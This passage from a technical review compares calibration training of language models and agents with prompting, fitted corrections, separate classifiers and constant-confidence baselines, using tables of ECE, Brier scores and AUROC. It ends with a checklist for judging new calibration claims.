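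Other prompts did less well. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE in the two instruction-following models and raised it in the two distilled ones. Asking three times and averaging the confidence of the most common answer barely helped any model except Llama-3.1-8B.

Liu and colleagues did not fit a correction, but one fitted to the plain prompt's results would almost certainly give a lower ECE than the trained models' average of 0.30. It could not reproduce the rise in AUROC from training, which is large for Llama-3.1-8B (0.146) but small for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (0.022). On this evidence, training was worthwhile for the first model but hardly worthwhile for the second.

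### Refusals with and without training

If a model can decline to answer, training and prompting can be compared by counting right and wrong answers instead of measuring calibration. *CalibraRL* gave the prompted and trained models the same five passages per question. The prompt told the model to answer only if confident and otherwise to say "I don't know". The shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined can be calculated from the paper's published measures.

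| Model and questions | Prompted: right, wrong, declined | Trained: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 27.5%, 36.6%, 36.0% | 26.5%, 12.1%, 61.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 51.1%, 23.8%, 25.1% | 60.9%, 15.0%, 24.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B, HotpotQA | 20.0%, 31.6%, 48.4% | 20.7%, 15.5%, 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 34.5%, 45.8%, 19.8% | 30.6%, 23.6%, 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 57.8%, 25.5%, 16.7% | 63.2%, 15.4%, 21.5% |
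| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 25.8%, 34.5%, 39.6% | 26.3%, 18.5%, 55.2% |

The most striking result is in the first row, where training cut wrong answers by two-thirds and right answers by only one point. Merely raising the prompted model's threshold for answering would match this only if it removed 67% of the wrong answers and under 4% of the right ones. A yes-or-no signal that accurate has an AUROC of about 0.82, well above the 0.61 to 0.73 that Liu and colleagues' models achieved with a plain prompt.

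Part of the gain probably comes from better reading rather than better judgement of when to decline. With LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, training raised the share of right answers by almost ten points and cut the share of wrong ones by nine, while the share of refusals hardly changed. A model trained only for accuracy, combined with a program that discards its least confident answers, would therefore be a stronger baseline than the prompted model. *CalibraRL* trained an accuracy-only model but did not test it with a confidence cut-off.

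The apparent benefit of training also depends on the prompt used for comparison. When the researchers added worked examples of answering and declining to LLaMA3-8B's prompt, the model answered 9.6% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly and 63.6% incorrectly. Using that result as the baseline would have greatly overstated the benefit of training.

### A temperature that nobody fitted

For search agents, Xuan and colleagues compared their training method against temperature scaling, but they fixed $T$ at 1.5 instead of fitting it. That setting lowers a confidence of 95% to 88%, a very small correction for an agent that is right less than half the time.

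A much cruder correction, always stating 50% confidence, would have beaten the trained agents on ECE in all nine comparisons. Its ECE would equal the distance between the agent's accuracy and 50%. For the accuracy-only 3B agent, this is 0.07 on Natural Questions, 0.23 on HotpotQA and 0.15 on SimpleQA-verified, compared with 0.30, 0.29 and 0.19 for the agent trained with the margin reward. Always stating 50% would also give a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the trained agents' scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with all three models, and worse only on SimpleQA-verified.

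So the reported falls in ECE are weak evidence that these agents needed training. AUROC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how well the correction was fitted. The margin reward raised AUROC by 0.055 to 0.099 in all nine comparisons with little loss of accuracy, and that improvement must have come from training. It should remain after a proper correction, so agents trained with the margin reward would probably also have better Brier scores than those trained only for accuracy.

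However, AUROC needs to be read alongside accuracy. RLCR gave the 3B agent an AUROC of 0.94 on Natural Questions but roughly halved its accuracy. The margin reward's advantage in AUROC also disappeared for two of the three models with live web search.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone cannot solve overconfidence in agents that use search. Their experiments don't test this, because the prompts explained how to use the tool but not how to judge confidence. A fairer comparison with training would use a prompt instructing the agent to lower its confidence when its sources disagreed or when no page stated the answer.

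### Asking for doubts, or training a second model

Damani and colleagues tested prompting more directly by giving their accuracy-only model the prompt that RLCR uses, which includes instructions to write down specific doubts before stating a confidence. On HotpotQA with all the evidence present, ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34, compared with 0.03 for the RLCR model. On the six other question sets, it fell from 0.46 to 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model.

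The prompt therefore achieved 9% of the improvement on HotpotQA and 28% elsewhere, much less than NOVA's rules did. It included a request for doubts but no guidance on how much each should lower the confidence. The model was also difficult to calibrate by prompting, since accuracy-only training had left nearly all its stated confidences between 90% and 100%.

Damani and colleagues also tried estimating the accuracy-only model's confidence separately, without changing the model. They trained two classifiers, each a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model, to read a question and response and predict whether the answer was right. One used log loss and the other squared error. A third method, called a probe, used less compute and applied a linear formula to the accuracy-only model's internal state. The fourth method used the least compute, since it only averaged the probabilities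 of the tokens in the answer and needed no training. Each cell gives ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA | Six other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, log loss | 0.07, 0.22, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.27, 0.58 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.09, 0.22, 0.65 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10, 0.24, 0.55 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.53 |
| Answer probability | 0.36, 0.36, 0.72 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.60 |
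| RLCR | 0.03, 0.21, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the two classifiers had a Brier score only 0.01 worse than RLCR's. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, they ranked answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 and the same ECE of 0.10. A classifier also can't reduce the model's accuracy, because it never changes an answer. But a developer has to train and run two large models.

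RLCR's clearest advantage is on unfamiliar questions. On these, the classifiers and the probe trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.38 and ranked answers less well than RLCR did. The gap was smaller for the models trained on mathematics. When these were tested on other subjects, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25 and the separate methods had 0.27 to 0.33.

Answer probability deserves more attention than it has received. On HotpotQA it ranked answers slightly better than RLCR did, and only the overall level of the probabilities was wrong. A fitted correction is designed to fix that and might have brought the Brier score close to RLCR's with almost no extra computation, but Damani and colleagues did not try one. Answer probability requires access to token probabilities, and it lost most of its advantage on other question sets.

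### Learning the average success rate

A model can also become better calibrated by learning a single number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the study of simulated household tasks, included a control agent that had the same training, except that its stated confidence was rewarded only for being in the right format, not for being accurate. Its ECE was 0.43, almost the same as the untrained agent's 0.42. With four versions of a calibration reward, ECE fell to between 0.05 and 0.12, so practice with the task and the format did not cause the improvement.

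Much of the improvement from training comes from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have an ECE of nearly zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The four trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, so the worst of them did no better than that. In the first three steps, where the success rate was 20%, always stating that rate would score 0.161, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157.

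The trained agents learned more than their average success rate. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the control's was 47%. In one check, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks when it always chose its most probable output. The trained agents could already distinguish some hard tasks from easy ones at the first step. But they were no better at predicting which attempt at the same task would succeed, except in the early steps of a second text-based game.

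Failed attempts at long tasks tend to run longer, so a late step is evidence of failure. Trained confidence on these tasks therefore also needs to be compared with a simple predictor that uses only the step number and response length, a comparison that single questions don't need. In tests on recorded runs from three environments, this predictor had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, while the trained confidence had 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. The study didn't try a better prompt or a fitted correction, either of which could have accounted for the agent's high failure rate.

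### Prompted frontier models

A developer who can choose any model could also prompt a much stronger one instead of training a small one. Some prompted frontier models are already fairly well calibrated. When the answers in Sánchez's tests are sorted into four bands of confidence, Anthropic's Fable 5 has an ECE of about 0.05 when the folder held only the relevant documents and 0.10 when it also held irrelevant ones. The figures for GPT-5.6-sol were 0.16 and 0.19. Both models may be better calibrated than this, because the original grader was too strict.

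*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found large differences between models, with Brier scores from 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The larger model did better within each generation, and GPT-5 did worse with low reasoning effort (0.141) than with the standard setting (0.117). *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. Under its prompts, models released after 2025 gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence than older models did. This makes the stated confidence more usable but doesn't show that it is calibrated, since a model can be consistently overconfident.

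None of these three studies includes a model trained for calibration, and the training studies above compare small models only with other small models. The missing experiment would give a prompted frontier model and a calibration-trained search agent the same questions, search engine and checker, and would fit a correction to each system.

In forecasting research, AlphaBet nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Forecast-Dojo. BLF, which prompts the same base model without training it, achieved 57% of the best trained agent's improvement in Brier score on Forecast-Dojo and 24% on FutureX. As with NOVA, prompting provided a substantial part of the gain from training, but not all of it.

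### A checklist for judging a new claim

1. Check that the trained and untrained models used the same documents, checker and prompt. If the trained model also had a better prompt, part of its gain may come from the prompt.
2. Find out how hard the researchers tried to improve the baseline prompt. If they used only a plain one, treat the reported gain as an upper limit on what training added.
3. Look for a correction fitted on separate questions, with an offset as well as a slope. A fixed temperature is not a serious baseline.
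4. Work out what a constant confidence would score. A model with accuracy $A$ that always states $A$ has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of $A(1-A)$, so at 45% accuracy the trained model's Brier score should be clearly below 0.25.
5. Compare AUROC between models of similar accuracy. With 500 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of a few hundredths may be chance.
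6. If the model can decline, ask for the shares of right, wrong and declined questions. Precision or ECE on answered questions alone can improve because the model has stopped attempting the hard ones.
7. Look for a control that had the same training without the calibration reward. For long tasks, also compare the trained confidence with the step number.
8. Check whether the result holds with a different retriever, subject or search engine, without fitting the correction again. A separate classifier or a fitted formula may do just as well on familiar questions, so this is where training has the most to prove.
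9. See how many times the researchers repeated the training. A difference of two points between single runs shows very little.
10. Add up the costs, including labelled questions, any second model, and longer responses. RLCR's responses on HotpotQA were nearly three times as long as those of the accuracy-only model, and a user pays for that length with every answer.
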